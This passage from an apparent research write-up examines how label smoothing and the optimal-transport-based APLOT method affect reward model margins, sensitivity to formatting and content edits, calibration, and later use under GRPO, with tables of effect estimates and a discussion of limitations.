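$$L=-\ln\sigma(m-\mu)$$

where μ is larger for pairs that are harder to tell apart. This has the same form as the earlier adaptive-margin loss, which sets no finite best margin for a hard label. With a softening of ε, the best margin for a single pair is finite, at $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+\mu$.

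To compute μ, the training program compares every preferred response in a batch with every rejected one. Each pair gets a penalty, which is high if the two responses have similar hidden states and the model gives them similar scores. Optimal transport then matches the preferred responses as a group with the rejected ones at the lowest total penalty, and μ is each preferred response's share of that total. In the original experiments, APLOT raised the RewardBench score of a small Gemma model from 64.5 to 74.1, while ordinary label smoothing lowered it to 61.1.

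Lin and colleagues used a version of APLOT in which score differences make up 90% of the cost. Li and colleagues had found that weighting score differences and similarity equally worked best, which may help explain why APLOT was less accurate than plain Bradley–Terry here. The table gives APLOT's extra reductions after the rescaling control.

| Labels | Content edits | Formatting edits |
|---|---|---|
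| Uniform | +0.032 (+0.006 to +0.066) | +0.019 (+0.006 to +0.031) |
| Matched | −0.019 (−0.059 to +0.020) | +0.005 (−0.030 to +0.026) |
| Shuffled | 0.000 (−0.041 to +0.034) | +0.016 (−0.002 to +0.035) |

Both intervals exclude zero only for uniform labels under APLOT. On average, the models' margins shrank by 14%, their response to content edits by 21% and their response to formatting edits by 25%. Common rescaling explains about 69% of the drop for content edits and 57% for formatting edits. Unless the rest is due to chance, it is a real change in relative weight.

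The uniform labels' extra reduction for content edits could well be due to chance. Shuffled labels should work as well as uniform ones on average, yet their extra reduction was zero. The uniform result also varied a lot between seeds, from 0.013 to 0.061, and an interval based on three seeds can't capture much of this variation. The formatting result is more convincing because uniform and shuffled labels gave similar extra reductions of 0.019 and 0.016.

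A further test of nine formatting edits shows that the extra reduction doesn't extend to lists. With uniform labels under APLOT, it averaged 0.011 over the nine edits, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.021. It was 0.042 for headings and 0.027 for italics, but −0.002 for both numbered and bulleted lists. So the models did respond less to lists than the hard-label models did, but common rescaling explains all of that reduction. (The figures for single edits are rough estimates.)

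The lower weight on formatting didn't make the models better at predicting preferences. After temperature scaling, the log loss under APLOT was 0.532 with uniform labels and 0.529 with hard ones.

### Mild smoothing and a single epoch

These models were only slightly overconfident, so smoothing had little to correct. If the hard-label Bradley–Terry margins were normally distributed, their average size of 1.5 implies an average confidence of about 0.77, close to the models' accuracy of 74.6%. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that reward models trained for about one epoch can be well calibrated.

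Softening the labels by 4% also sets a high limit on the margin, since the loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of about 3.2, more than twice the average of the hard-label models. Most margins never come near this limit in one epoch, and smoothing mainly compresses margins that conflicting labels already restrain.

Training for more than one epoch could give a different result. In the worked example, softening the labels by 4% lowers the weight of length only from 0.85 to 0.77 before memorisation begins. Once the model has memorised the pairs, the weight stops rising at 1.27 with softened labels but keeps rising with hard ones. Most of the benefit of softening in that model therefore comes in later epochs, which Lin and colleagues didn't study.

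Real reward models appear to memorise their training data in later epochs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models for three epochs and found that the training loss dropped sharply after each one, which it interprets as a sign of memorisation.

Some evidence suggests that smoothing helps more in longer training. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained music reward models to convergence on automatically generated labels, then fine-tuned them on human preferences. Without smoothing, the first stage made the models overconfident, and their loss on human data rose substantially. With smoothing, accuracy after fine-tuning was 77.8% instead of 75.2% on musical quality and 74.0% instead of 71.0% on how well the music matched the request. But the training with smoothing also used a shorter first stage of 1.5 epochs, so some of the gain may come from stopping earlier.

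Model size is another limitation. DeBERTa-v3-base is much smaller than the language models that developers now turn into reward models, and its input was limited to 512 tokens for the prompt and response together. A larger model could memorise individual pairs more easily, and it might also detect quality well enough to depend less on surface features. The regression that set the matched labels used the same encoder, so its estimates of how clear each pair is may be closer to the reward models' estimates than a human judge's would be.

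Lin and colleagues trained no policies, so it remains unclear whether the smaller scores are useful in practice. Multiplying all scores by 0.83 has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the penalty β by about 20%. Even this effect can disappear under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *WorldPM* both describe how GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms that this cancels any common positive factor. A GRPO policy would therefore be affected only by changes in relative weight, such as the small reduction for headings under APLOT.
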